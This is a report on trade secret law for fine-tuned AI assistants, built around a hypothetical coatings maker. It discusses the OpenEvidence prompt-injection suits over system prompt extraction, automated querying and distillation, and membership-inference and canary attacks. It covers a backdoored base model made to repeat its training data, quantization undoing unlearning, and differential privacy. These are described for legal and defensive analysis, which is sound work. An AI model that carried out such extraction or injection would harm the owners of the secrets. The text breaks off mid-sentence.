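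Both examples show that it is hard to undo the use of information in a complex system, which is a good reason to be careful, but neither shows that an owner loses a secret by putting it into a model that only people bound to confidentiality can use. Waymo was trying to protect its secrets from a competitor, and its case would have made little sense if their spread inside Uber had already ended its rights. The Everalbum order concerned personal data and what the company had to delete.

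The licence also protects only what passes through the licensed service. In surveys reported by Bloomberg Government, about four in ten employees said they had entered sensitive workplace information into AI tools without permission. If one of the fourteen engineers pasted the cure schedule into a personal chatbot account, the company would be much closer to Trinidad's position, though it could at least show that it had forbidden such use.

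### Employees who query the assistant

Once the assistant is running, it may reveal the schedule to any of the 586 employees without clearance. If their employment contracts require them to keep company information confidential, these disclosures should not end the schedule's trade secret status. Vanguard Lawyers Tokyo's *Revisions to Trade Secret Management Guidelines* summarises METI's view of a very similar case, in which a company trains a model on one division's secrets and the model reveals them to another division. According to the summary, this alone does not end confidentiality, but the information stops being secret if the second division passes it on to unspecified outsiders.

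METI does not expect a company to approve access person by person and accepts access for a whole department that needs the information. The coatings maker is in a harder position because it limited access to fourteen people, then gave all 600 employees a tool that does not enforce that limit. A defendant would probably question how serious the restriction had been. The company could reply that every employee was still under a duty of confidence and that the plants needed the advice.

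The company would also have to show that employees knew the advice was confidential. METI explains that its secrecy requirement is meant to let people know which information they must protect. A confidential manual can have a warning on the cover, but a technician who asks the model about pinholes gets two temperatures and two times in a chat window, and might repeat them to a customer without realising that they are secret. A notice on every answer would help, although staff may soon ignore it because it would also appear on routine answers, such as advice on cleaning the ovens.

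### Customers with an account

Customers have no employment contract, so any duty of confidence has to come from the assistant's terms of use. Those terms would need to forbid customers from disclosing the answers or using them for other purposes. This is awkward for a troubleshooting service, because customers have to use the advice on their own production lines. They might agree not to pass it to competitors, but it would be difficult to supervise many customers.

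The closest case involves OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical professionals. OpenEvidence alleged that its competitor Pathway had posed as a medical professional and tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. To show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret, OpenEvidence cited encryption, terms of use that prohibited such attacks, and training the model to resist them. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, see two weaknesses that other companies could share. If users can get in with an easily obtained identification number, a defendant can argue that access was effectively unrestricted. If the terms do not clearly limit what users may do with the answers, the owner may struggle under both contract and trade secret law.

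OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025, after another defendant had bought the company, so that case led to no ruling on these arguments. The coatings maker would be in a weaker position anyway, because its customer would have asked the assistant an ordinary question rather than tricked it.

### When the owner knows the model may leak

If a model easily reveals its training data, that may be evidence that the owner was careless. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy argues that information anyone can extract with simple prompts is "quite arguably" not under reasonable protection. Some courts have reached a similar conclusion about software when a company released features that users could plainly see without requiring confidentiality.

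However, Hrdy notes that courts give considerable weight to passwords, other security measures and terms of use. A comment on the model statute that most US states have adopted says that owners need not take extreme or unduly expensive precautions, and METI similarly warns that expecting impregnable security is unrealistic. A single leak therefore doesn't prove that the owner's measures were unreasonable.

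A further difficulty, raised by Law Bulletin Media (2025), is that even a model's developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. It asks what reasonable measures could mean for such a system. An owner might argue that it could not have prevented an answer it could not predict, but unpredictability is also a reason to keep the most valuable secrets out of the training data.

A standard summary of US law, cited by the legal scholar John Sprankling in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, helps to weigh these arguments. The relevant factors are how foreseeable the leak was and how much effective precautions would have cost, given the secret's value. The coatings maker does badly on this test if it gives customers the same assistant as its staff. Published extraction experiments make a leak foreseeable. Leaving out the forty records would remove the most obvious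 source of a leak, and the assistant would lose only one good remedy. The risk is also harder to justify because the schedule took two years of trials, which makes it valuable.

Testing the model could help or hurt the company. If the tests reveal the schedule and the company withdraws the assistant to fix the problem, it has good evidence that it took care. If it releases the assistant anyway, the results show that it knew about the leak. Not testing is also risky, because Gershenson and Pope expect that courts may come to require companies with public-facing models to test for extraction, log use and document their response to leaks.

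### A chatbot open to everyone

The schedule is most at risk if the sales department puts the assistant on the company's public website. Visitors have no duty to keep what they learn confidential unless enforceable terms require it. The company may lose the trade secret even if it didn't intend to disclose it. Mondaq's *ChatGPT Business Use May Cause Loss of Trade Secret Protections* quotes a 1985 appeals court decision that disclosure ends a trade secret "even if inadvertent or accidental".

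It is less clear when the secret would be lost. Putting the chatbot online does not by itself reveal the schedule to anyone, and revealing it to one visitor does not make it generally known in the industry. Sprankling cites *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, in which a California court said that a secret posted on the internet might remain a trade secret if the post was obscure or short-lived enough. METI takes a similar view of secrets that criminals publish on the dark web. The coatings maker could use this argument if it took the chatbot down within hours and could show from its logs that only one or two people had received the schedule.

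But under *Monsanto*, disclosure to people with no duty of confidence is enough to extinguish the right. The court in *Trinidad* used that rule to decide whether she had taken reasonable measures, so it did not matter how many people had learned her ideas. A court that took the same approach could find that the coatings maker lost its secret by opening the chatbot without adequate protection, even if few people had noticed.

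The effort needed to obtain the schedule should also matter. According to Sprankling, most courts judge whether information is readily ascertainable by the time, effort and expense of acquiring it. METI's guidance on reverse engineering, as Vanguard Lawyers Tokyo describe it, treats selling a product as disclosing the secret inside it if anyone can work it out very easily, but not if this takes special skill and a long time. By analogy, a chatbot that gives the schedule in reply to an ordinary question about pinholes has made it readily ascertainable. If an attacker would have to sort through 40,000 responses, as in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, the company has a much better argument.

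A chatbot might also give the right schedule once and several wrong ones. The company could then argue that nobody can learn the secret from answers they can't trust. That argument would help only a little against a competitor that could test the schedules in its own ovens.

### Could AI work out the secret anyway?

Some lawyers fear that AI will weaken trade secrets even for firms that never put them into a model. Sprankling argues that courts have always used human abilities as the standard for whether information is readily ascertainable, and will have to use AI's abilities instead. A person might need hundreds of hours to compile a list of likely customers, while an AI system could produce one quickly from public sources. He argues that if a rival's system could produce the same list, the list should no longer count as a secret. He suggests that even the Coca-Cola formula might lose protection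 this way.

This would also change what an owner has to prove. Owners have traditionally pointed to the time and money they spent on a secret to show that it was hard to discover. According to Sprankling, an owner who used AI to develop the information might have to show that no publicly available system would give the same answer to a similar prompt.

Under US law, according to a summary Sprankling cites, a secret is not readily ascertainable merely because someone could theoretically piece it together from scattered publications. METI likewise protects a combination of public facts if collecting them would take considerable time and cost. But Sprankling argues that AI removes much of that time and cost, so these rules may give less protection as the systems improve.

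Hrdy, in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, accepts that the risk of employees sharing secrets with chatbots slightly raises the standard of protection expected of companies, but expects them to adapt as they did to the internet. IPWatchdog adds that losing some secrets might not be bad, since information that AI can easily assemble from public sources arguably doesn't deserve protection.

The cure schedule is harder to discover than a customer list because the company found it by experiment. A public model might suggest a cooler first stage, but if no public source gives the exact temperatures and times, someone would still have to find them by coating and baking test parts. A rival can lawfully find the schedule this way if it does the work itself. But if a rival using AI to plan its trials could find the schedule in two weeks, the two years the coatings maker spent would no longer be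 good evidence that the schedule was hard to discover.

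## When is drawing a secret out of a model unlawful?

It is unlawful to take a trade secret out of a model by improper means, such as lying to get an account, or to use or disclose the secret despite a duty not to. Someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a secret in reply has probably done nothing wrong yet, though what they do with it may be unlawful. The hardest case is a rival who has a genuine account but breaks its terms, because US courts have not settled how trade secret law treats that.

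### Acquisition, use and disclosure

US federal law forbids misappropriating a trade secret, which can mean acquiring, using or disclosing it. Acquiring a secret is unlawful only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Under the U.S. Code, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one.

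Using or disclosing a secret is unlawful in more situations than acquiring it. Someone who obtained a secret honestly can still break the law by using or disclosing it without consent if they knew or had reason to know that it came with a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. The U.S. Code applies the same rule to a secret that came through a thief or someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.

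Independent discovery and reverse engineering are both expressly lawful ways to learn a secret. Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out how its maker produced it. According to the ABA's *The Economic Espionage Act* (2017), a handbook for lawyers, every state's trade secret law permits it. A competitor that buys the coatings maker's powder and bakes test panels until the pinholes stop may use the baking schedule it finds, even if it is identical to the secret one.

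The European Union's directive takes a similar approach. Article 3 permits independent discovery, as well as observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in one's possession. Article 4 forbids unauthorised access to files that contain a secret, and the use or disclosure of a secret in breach of a duty. Other conduct is lawful only if it conforms to "honest commercial practices", a standard that leaves judges a good deal of discretion. The preamble also says that reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful unless a contract forbids it, so a ban in the terms of use may help an owner more in Europe than in the United States.

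### A rival who queries the assistant

Suppose a competitor opens a customer account to use the coatings maker's assistant. It accepts terms that forbid automated querying and the use of answers to develop competing products. It then runs a script that submits questions about every common coating fault on every type of metal, and one of the answers contains the cure schedule.

If the competitor gave a false name or posed as a customer, the coatings maker has a fairly strong claim, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. If the competitor gave its real name, the main complaint is that it broke the terms. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, calls it an open question whether such a breach turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. The coatings maker can argue that the competitor accepted restrictions on a service, whereas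 someone who buys a product and takes it apart has usually promised nothing. The competitor can respond that the statute refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, and a promise not to automate queries is not a promise to keep the answers secret. The coatings maker's terms would therefore be stronger if they also required confidentiality.

Hrdy doubts that a contractual ban can protect a secret that is easy to get from a public chatbot. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), she said that information is still easy to ascertain even if a company labels an AI product "no reverse engineering" and then releases it to the public. She is questioning whether the information is still secret, so her objection is weaker if the coatings maker opens accounts only to customers it has checked.

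The terms may also be less enforceable than they appear. Henderson and Lemley (2025) urge policymakers to be cautious about taking AI companies' terms at face value before courts have tested them. They argue that legislation, rather than private contracts, should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. A court that shared their view might still enforce a clear promise of confidentiality between two businesses but hesitate to enforce a broad ban on learning from a model's answers.

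### The OpenEvidence suits

The lawsuits that came closest to testing these questions were about system prompts, not fine-tuning data. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued three competitors in 2025.

In February, OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie of dozens of prompt injection attacks, in which a user disguises an instruction to the model as a normal question. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie, who lives in Montreal, registered using the identification number of a medical professional in Florida. The complaint distinguished these attacks from benchmarking, the common practice of testing a competitor's product. It compared benchmarking to tasting a rival's soda, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

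Pathway Medical answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the core allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat on a platform anyone could use. Pathway said the chatbot had only replied, in various words, that the question was outside its scope. It argued that misappropriation requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, so a failed attempt isn't enough. It complained that OpenEvidence had never said what in its system prompt was secret, and pointed out that Anthropic publishes some of its own system prompts. On the false credentials, Pathway replied that Mullie was a licensed Canadian doctor with no US number to enter, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had opened Pathway accounts in a similar way.

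The court never ruled on these arguments, because OpenEvidence withdrew the suit after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that the withdrawal was without prejudice, which left OpenEvidence free to sue again, and that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity.

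By then the trade secret theory was in doubt in that case too. Doximity's side had argued that the system prompt was not secret because any member of the public could ask the chatbot for it. The law firm Steptoe, citing the court filings, says that OpenEvidence responded by amending its complaint to drop its trade secret and copyright claims. Its breach of contract claim survived a further motion to dismiss. The defendants later admitted that they had caused queries about a system prompt.

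| Defendant | Filed in 2025 | Trade secret claim | How the suit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 26 February | Yes, over the system prompt | OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025 |
| Doximity | 20 June | Yes at first, but OpenEvidence dropped it | The parties settled by October 2026 |
| Veracity Health | 26 June | None | The parties settled in autumn 2025 |

The Veracity suit was closer to the coatings maker's problem with a rival. OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity had asked more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a model that imitated OpenEvidence's. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition. Steptoe suggests that OpenEvidence left out a trade secret claim because a model's answers are visible to every user. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported a settlement at the start of November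 2025. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the last of the three disputes ended in October 2026.

The coatings maker would have one advantage over OpenEvidence, because its cure schedule took two years of trials and has obvious commercial value. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, described system prompts as a thin layer of instructions rather than deep secrets. But OpenEvidence could say that its model was never supposed to reveal the system prompt, whereas the coatings maker trained its assistant to give advice on pinholes. The answer containing the schedule therefore looks like a visible feature, and *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) notes that courts usually protect visible features far less than the hidden workings behind them.

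### Forty-three million questions

The best precedent for a claim based on automated querying is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2020. Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. As Tishler explains, the court accepted that no single quote was a trade secret, but said that taking so many by machine might well be improper. Compulife had invited the public to look up as many quotes as a person could, and a bot can collect far more. In 2024, the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's database.

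Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distilling a rival's model. The analogy fits the coatings maker's broader know-how well, because that know-how is spread over thousands of answers. A person asking one question a minute would need about 667 hours to collect the 40,000 responses in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment. A script could collect them in a few days, and that kind of difference mattered in *Compulife*.

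The analogy is much weaker for the cure schedule, because a competitor could get all of it by typing a single question about pinholes. The court thought it unlikely that manual queries would ever be improper. A person might also be able to estimate manually how common each defect is, since Huang and colleagues needed only 500 generated conversations to estimate one proportion accurately.

Courts' view of what counts as an extraordinary effort may also change. The court in *Compulife* compared the bot to aerial photography. Another appeals court had treated that as potentially improper in 1970, in a case where someone hired a photographer to fly over a chemical plant under construction. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg Law that this was expensive then, but today anyone can open Google Earth. He expects a similar arms race over AI, in which a court will eventually say that a model's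 owner did enough even though a clever user got past its defences. Automated querying could also come to seem ordinary as more businesses use AI agents to gather information.

A distilled model can also reach people who did not query the original model. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds a product on a freely available model without knowing that the model's developer distilled it in breach of another company's terms. The start-up's liability would depend on whether it knew or had reason to know where the knowledge came from. Tishler points out that lawmakers designed this test for secrets that pass between identifiable people and companies, and it is unclear how much checking it would require of someone who downloads a model.

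### A customer who learns the schedule by chance

A customer who asks a coatings maker's model about blisters on galvanised brackets and receives the full cure schedule has not used improper means. If the terms of use require confidentiality, the customer may not pass the schedule on or use it for a purpose the terms forbid. If they don't, the coatings maker can turn to a narrower US rule on secrets that people learn by accident or mistake.

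Under this rule, a person commits misappropriation by using or disclosing a secret without consent if, before materially changing their position, they knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and that they had learned it by accident or mistake. Suppose the customer gets the answer on 1 March, and the coatings maker finds it in the logs and sends a warning on 10 March. A customer who had only saved the answer by then could not use or disclose it without consent, but one who had already bought new oven controls for two-stage baking, suspecting nothing, would have a good argument for continuing. The statute does not define a material change of position, and a few test bakes might not be enough.

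The warning might fail for other reasons. The statute forbids use without "express or implied consent", and a company that offers customers a troubleshooting service seems to consent to them using its advice. The coatings maker would have to persuade a court that it consented to ordinary advice but not to this particular answer. The customer could also argue that the company was careless. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of US law, makes an exception to the accident rule when the owner's failure to take reasonable precautions caused the accident.

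The EU directive has no separate rule on secrets obtained by accident, so a court would probably ask whether the customer had a duty of confidence and whether it acted honestly.

### A supplier's secrets in the training data

The coatings maker could also be the defendant. Suppose its resin supplier gave it confidential handling instructions, and the company agreed to use them only to store and process the resin. An employee later includes the instructions in the 8,000 fine-tuning records.

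The company acquired the instructions lawfully, so any liability must come from use or disclosure. It may have disclosed them before training, by sending the records to an outside vendor. Fine-tuning on them is arguably use, since US courts generally apply that term to any exploitation likely to harm the owner or enrich the user. The company could answer that an assistant for its own operators helps them process the resin, which is what the agreement allowed. That defence would be much weaker if customers could also query the assistant, especially if it gave the supplier's instructions to people who buy resin from someone else.

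The company would have a weak defense if it said that nobody noticed the file among 8,000 others. Misappropriation does not require an intention to harm the supplier, and a company that signed a confidentiality agreement has reason to know about its duty. The vendor, by contrast, may have had no reason to suspect that some of the records belonged to another firm. But it can no longer claim ignorance if the supplier tells it and it keeps using those records to improve its own products.

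The coatings maker can reduce this risk by checking each record's origin before training. Searching only for documents marked confidential would miss an engineer's note that paraphrases the supplier's instructions.

### A rival that hires an engineer

A competitor might not need to query the model if it can hire one of the fourteen engineers who know the schedule. *xAI v. OpenAI* suggests how much the coatings maker would then have to show. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged in 2025 that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. OpenAI responded in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the secrets.

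In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's employee poaching and trade secret claims against OpenAI but let xAI try again. Law360's *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the allegations concerned eight former xAI employees rather than misconduct by OpenAI. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes the judge as finding no facts showing that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal secrets, or that they had used any stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

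The revised complaint relied on OpenAI's recruitment of a former xAI engineer, and Lin dismissed it on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. This time she did not allow xAI to amend the complaint.

A rival could therefore ask one of the engineers in an interview about their experience with galvanised steel with little legal risk. The risk would be far greater if it asked for the oven settings, or if the engineer brought the company's logs and the rival fine-tuned its own model on them. The engineer could be personally liable in either case, because the ruling concerned what xAI had to allege against the new employer.

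Tishler describes a less obvious case, in which a departing employee knows which questions most efficiently draw out a model's abilities. For example, an engineer who had helped test the coatings maker's assistant might know which prompts make it reveal the schedule. Tishler suggests that this knowledge could itself be a trade secret, even if the employee takes no files.

### Tracing an answer to a secret

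Both xAI rulings came before the two sides had to argue about what was inside OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, written after the February ruling, suggests this argument might have been xAI's harder problem, because it would have had to show that a particular stolen file had shaped a model.

The coatings maker's evidence would depend on whose model was involved. If a rival extracted the schedule from the company's own assistant, the company could use its logs to identify which account received it, when, and after which questions. That would be good evidence of acquisition, but the company would still have to show that the rival used the schedule. If the rival began baking galvanised parts at exactly 135 °C for nine minutes within weeks of the query, and had no record of trials, it would struggle to claim independent discovery.

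If the secret is inside a rival's model, the company has no such logs. Membership tests can rarely identify a single document reliably enough, and a matching answer might come from the rival's own experiments. A shared mistake is stronger evidence, since two companies are unlikely to invent the same wrong batch reference independently. The best evidence would probably be the rival's training files and query records, but the coatings maker could obtain these only if its complaint wasn't dismissed before the court ordered their disclosure.

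Even a large archive of the assistant's answers might not prove that the rival had trained on them. In another of Tishler's examples, the defendant says that it used a competitor's answers only to check its own model. Training and checking both involve sending many structured questions and saving the replies, so the dispute would depend on what the defendant did with the answers afterward.

### Orders against a model

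A US court can forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, order a defendant to take steps to protect the secret, and award damages. In exceptional circumstances it can let the defendant keep using the secret in return for a royalty, which might suit a defendant that has already rebuilt a production line around it. The European Union's directive provides for similar remedies, and lets courts order the destruction of electronic files that contain or embody a secret, which seems broad enough to cover an adapter.

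No published trade secret judgment appears to have ordered a company to delete a fine-tuned language model. OpenEvidence's complaint sought the destruction of Pathway's products, according to Pathway, but the case ended before the court ruled on that request. The nearest orders are from the US Federal Trade Commission and concern personal data. They include the Everalbum order and a 2022 settlement that required the former Weight Watchers company to destroy algorithms it had derived from children's data. Both companies agreed to these terms, so neither order shows what a judge would impose on an unwilling defendant in a trade secret case.

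Courts can also issue a narrower order. In 2017, the judge in *Waymo v. Uber* ordered Uber to return the downloaded files and take the engineer at the centre of the dispute off the relevant sensor work, but let its self-driving programme continue. A similar order might require a rival to stop its model from answering questions about galvanised steel. That would be easy to describe but hard to supervise, because the schedule would still be in the model's weights.

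For a fine-tuned model, the cleanest remedy is to delete the adapter and train a new one from the original base model without the disputed records. If the resin supplier won such an order, the coatings maker would have to repeat the training run on slightly fewer than 8,000 records, at modest cost. It would also have to remove any other notes that repeated the supplier's instructions, and delete old copies of the adapter and any models trained on its answers. A vendor that had mixed the records into a product for the whole industry would have to spend much more.

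### Whether unlearning works

That cost makes machine unlearning attractive. The term usually refers to further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A defendant could offer to have the model unlearn the schedule and then show that the model no longer outputs it, but this would not prove that the model had lost the knowledge.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave an attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The attacker fine-tuned the model on those facts, then asked it about others that could not be guessed from them. This recovered 88 per cent of the model's accuracy before unlearning. The facts came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger found signs that facts added by later fine-tuning are easier to remove, which is somewhat encouraging for a firm trying to remove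 a cure schedule.

Compressing a model can restore most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. The models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. That figure rose to 83 per cent after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to save memory. They thought unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

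A judge who accepts unlearning in place of deletion should therefore ask for more than a list of questions the model fails to answer. An independent expert could compress the model, fine-tune it on related records that do not contain the schedule, and then ask it about pinholes in many different ways. If the model gave the two temperatures, the defendant would have to retrain from a copy that had never been trained on them.

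## How far do differential privacy and similar methods limit leakage?

Unlike unlearning, differential privacy (DP) limits what a model learns in the first place. It can stop the model from revealing much about any single training record, but it gives little or no protection to a secret that appears in forty records. A DP setting strict enough to hide the cure schedule would probably also stop the assistant from learning much from the other records. A newer method that combines two models loses less accuracy in tests, but it works only if one of the two never trained on the secret.

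### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the coatings maker could train its assistant twice, once on all 8,000 records and once without a particular trial report. Training involves chance, so either run could produce many different models. DP requires both runs to have nearly the same chance of producing any given kind of model. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

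Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the models that recommend 135 °C for galvanised steel. Epsilon limits how much one record can multiply the chance that training produces such a model. Delta is a small extra allowance, roughly the probability that the limit fails.

The table shows how three values of epsilon limit someone's ability to tell whether a document was in the training data. It ignores delta, and both right-hand columns give the maximum that the guarantee permits.

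| ε | e^ε | An attacker's 50% suspicion could rise to | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An epsilon of 8 doesn't rule out an attack that identifies practically every training document. A model trained at that setting may still resist real attacks, but it has no mathematical guarantee of doing so.

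Unlike an output filter, differential privacy with a small epsilon guarantees a tight limit on how much any one training record can affect what an attacker learns. The limit holds regardless of what the attacker already knows, how many questions they ask, or whether they steal the weights. It also covers paraphrases, because it restricts how much an answer can depend on one record, whatever the wording.

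### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. **Clip each record's gradient.** A gradient is the list of weight changes that would most reduce the loss on a record. If it is longer than a set limit, the software shrinks it to the limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
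2. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients in a batch, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the weights.
3. **Account for the total.** Every update can reveal a little more about the records, so the software keeps a running total of epsilon and delta. With 8,000 records in batches of 80, three passes take 300 updates. If each update had an epsilon of 0.01, simple addition would give a total of 3. More refined accounting can usually prove a lower total for the same noise.

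Clipping most affects records like those containing the cure schedule, because the secret temperatures produce large gradients. With LoRA, the software clips only the adapter's gradients and adds noise to them, because the base model's weights stay fixed.

The amount of noise in an update doesn't depend on how many records are in the batch. A firm with millions of records can use very large batches, in which the noise is small relative to the combined gradients. The coatings maker has only 8,000 records, so it will lose more accuracy for the same guarantee.

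The company also has to decide what counts as one record. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) joined all the texts in each dataset, split them into chunks of 256 tokens, and protected each chunk as a separate record. A trial report of 1,000 tokens would fill about four chunks. At an epsilon of 8 for each chunk, the guarantee for the whole report would weaken to an epsilon of 32.

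### Measured protection

Marek and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research centre, tested how well differential privacy works against real attacks. Their main experiments fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights, in four ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, training only the last layer, and prefix tuning, which trains a set of artificial inputs placed ahead of the text. Some datasets resembled the model's pretraining data (books, computer code and Enron emails), while others differed from it (chat dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia articles).

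The strongest attack was a membership inference attack that compares the target with a reference model. The attacker trains the reference model from the same base model and in the same way as the target, but on other records from the same dataset. A weaker attack compares the target only with the original base model. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four ways of fine-tuning. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

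| Fine-tuning data | Attacker's reference model | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining data | Fine-tuned on similar records | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Similar to the pretraining data | Fine-tuned on similar records | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | Base model only | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Similar to the pretraining data | Base model only | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

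A competitor that downloads the coatings maker's base model can run only the weaker attack, which did little better than chance even at an epsilon of 8. The stronger attack requires records much like the company's own. A former vendor that kept some of the 8,000 records would have them, and an engineer who took files to a new job might too.

Some of the figures for the stronger attack are surprisingly high, since an epsilon of 0.1 should limit the AUC of any attack on a single independent record to e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.53. Chunking may partly explain this, because neighbouring chunks of a text are related but the guarantee covers each one separately. Marek and colleagues also report the attack's best result from a search over its settings, which tends to raise the score. The table is therefore better evidence of which conditions increase leakage than of exactly how much protection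 a given epsilon provides.

At the same epsilon, leakage depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. On data similar to the pretraining data, the stronger attack scored 0.52 against LoRA and 0.75 against full fine-tuning at an epsilon of 0.1. At an epsilon of 8, the attack scored 0.98 on the chat dialogues when only the last layer was trained. It also identified nearly all the training texts after full fine-tuning of a slightly larger model, Pythia 1.4B. Marek and colleagues conclude that a firm needs an epsilon of about 0.1 or less for effective protection, and that LoRA generally offers the best balance of privacy and usefulness.

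Leakage seems to depend more on how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data than on whether the model has seen the text before. Fine-tuning on books from the pretraining data leaked about as much as fine-tuning on similar books that the model had never seen. Batch records, which look little like public text, may therefore be somewhat less exposed than troubleshooting notes, which read more like emails or forum posts.

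Marek and colleagues also planted canaries. They put a string of ten tokens, such as random fragments or invisible characters, in front of 1 per cent of the training texts, then checked how the model ranked each planted string against 256 strings that it had not seen. They expressed the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A string ranked first among 256 candidates has an exposure of 8, and strings that the model hasn't memorised average about 1.44. For random strings in data unlike the pretraining data, average exposure was 4.70 without differential privacy, roughly equivalent to tenth place. It fell to 1.64 at an epsilon of 8 and 1.59 at an epsilon of 0.1, both close to chance.

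Full fine-tuning on data similar to the pretraining data was the one odd exception. The exposure of random strings was 1.56 at an epsilon of 8 but 3.74 at an epsilon of 0.1, which should protect them more. A firm that uses DP should therefore still test its finished model for leakage. Because the test used a different string for each text, it can't show how well DP would protect one secret stated in forty records.

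### The cost in usefulness

The noise added by differential privacy hides what a model learned from a record by making the model learn less. The table shows how much worse a model fine-tuned with LoRA on the chat dialogues can perform as a result. It gives the loss on new dialogues, where lower is better, and a summary score, which measures how many words the model's summaries share with human ones.

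| Model | Loss | Summary score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.747 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 2.313 | 44.0 |
| ε = 8 | 2.462 | 38.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.761 | 17.9 |

At an epsilon of 8, the model kept about two-thirds of the improvement in loss. At 0.1, it predicted new dialogues slightly worse than it had before fine-tuning. On the German articles, even an epsilon of 8 eliminated the benefit. These results may overstate how much differential privacy reduces usefulness, because Marek and colleagues chose training settings that gave similar losses across the four methods, rather than those that would have made each model most useful. But at the setting they recommend for privacy, fine-tuning no longer helped on either dataset.

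The trade-off was worse when Zhang and colleagues tested DP against their backdoored base model. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 maths problems, then used the backdoor to make it repeat them. Without DP, the outputs scored an average of 50.9 out of 100 for how closely they matched the start of a real training problem. DP cut that average to between 0.9 and 1.3, but the model's accuracy on a standard maths test fell from 14.0 per cent to between 1.2 and 4.6 per cent, and training needed about one and a half times as much memory and time.

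Zhang and colleagues used epsilons from 4 to 100. At 100, the formal guarantee is worthless because it allows one training record to change the probability of an output by a factor of e^100, a 44-digit number. The guarantee therefore can't explain why the backdoor still recovered almost nothing. More likely, clipping and noise kept the model from learning much about the problems, which would also explain its poor accuracy. If so, the model leaked little because it had learned little, and the coatings maker could get the same protection by not fine-tuning.

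### One secret in forty records

The guarantee concerns datasets that differ in one record, and the cure schedule is in forty. To find out how well DP protects the schedule, the coatings maker has to compare training on all 8,000 records with training on the 7,960 that don't state it. It can get from one dataset to the other by removing the forty records one at a time. Each removal can change the chance of a given result by a factor of e^ε, so forty removals can change it by

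e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(40ε)

A group of 40 records has a guarantee of 40ε. If epsilon is 0.1 for each record, the group's epsilon is 4, so the group's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 55. If epsilon is 8 for each record, the group's epsilon is 320 and the limit is a factor of about 10^139, which gives no meaningful protection.

Delta grows even faster than epsilon. Every removal adds a new delta, and the later removals multiply the ones already there, so the total is

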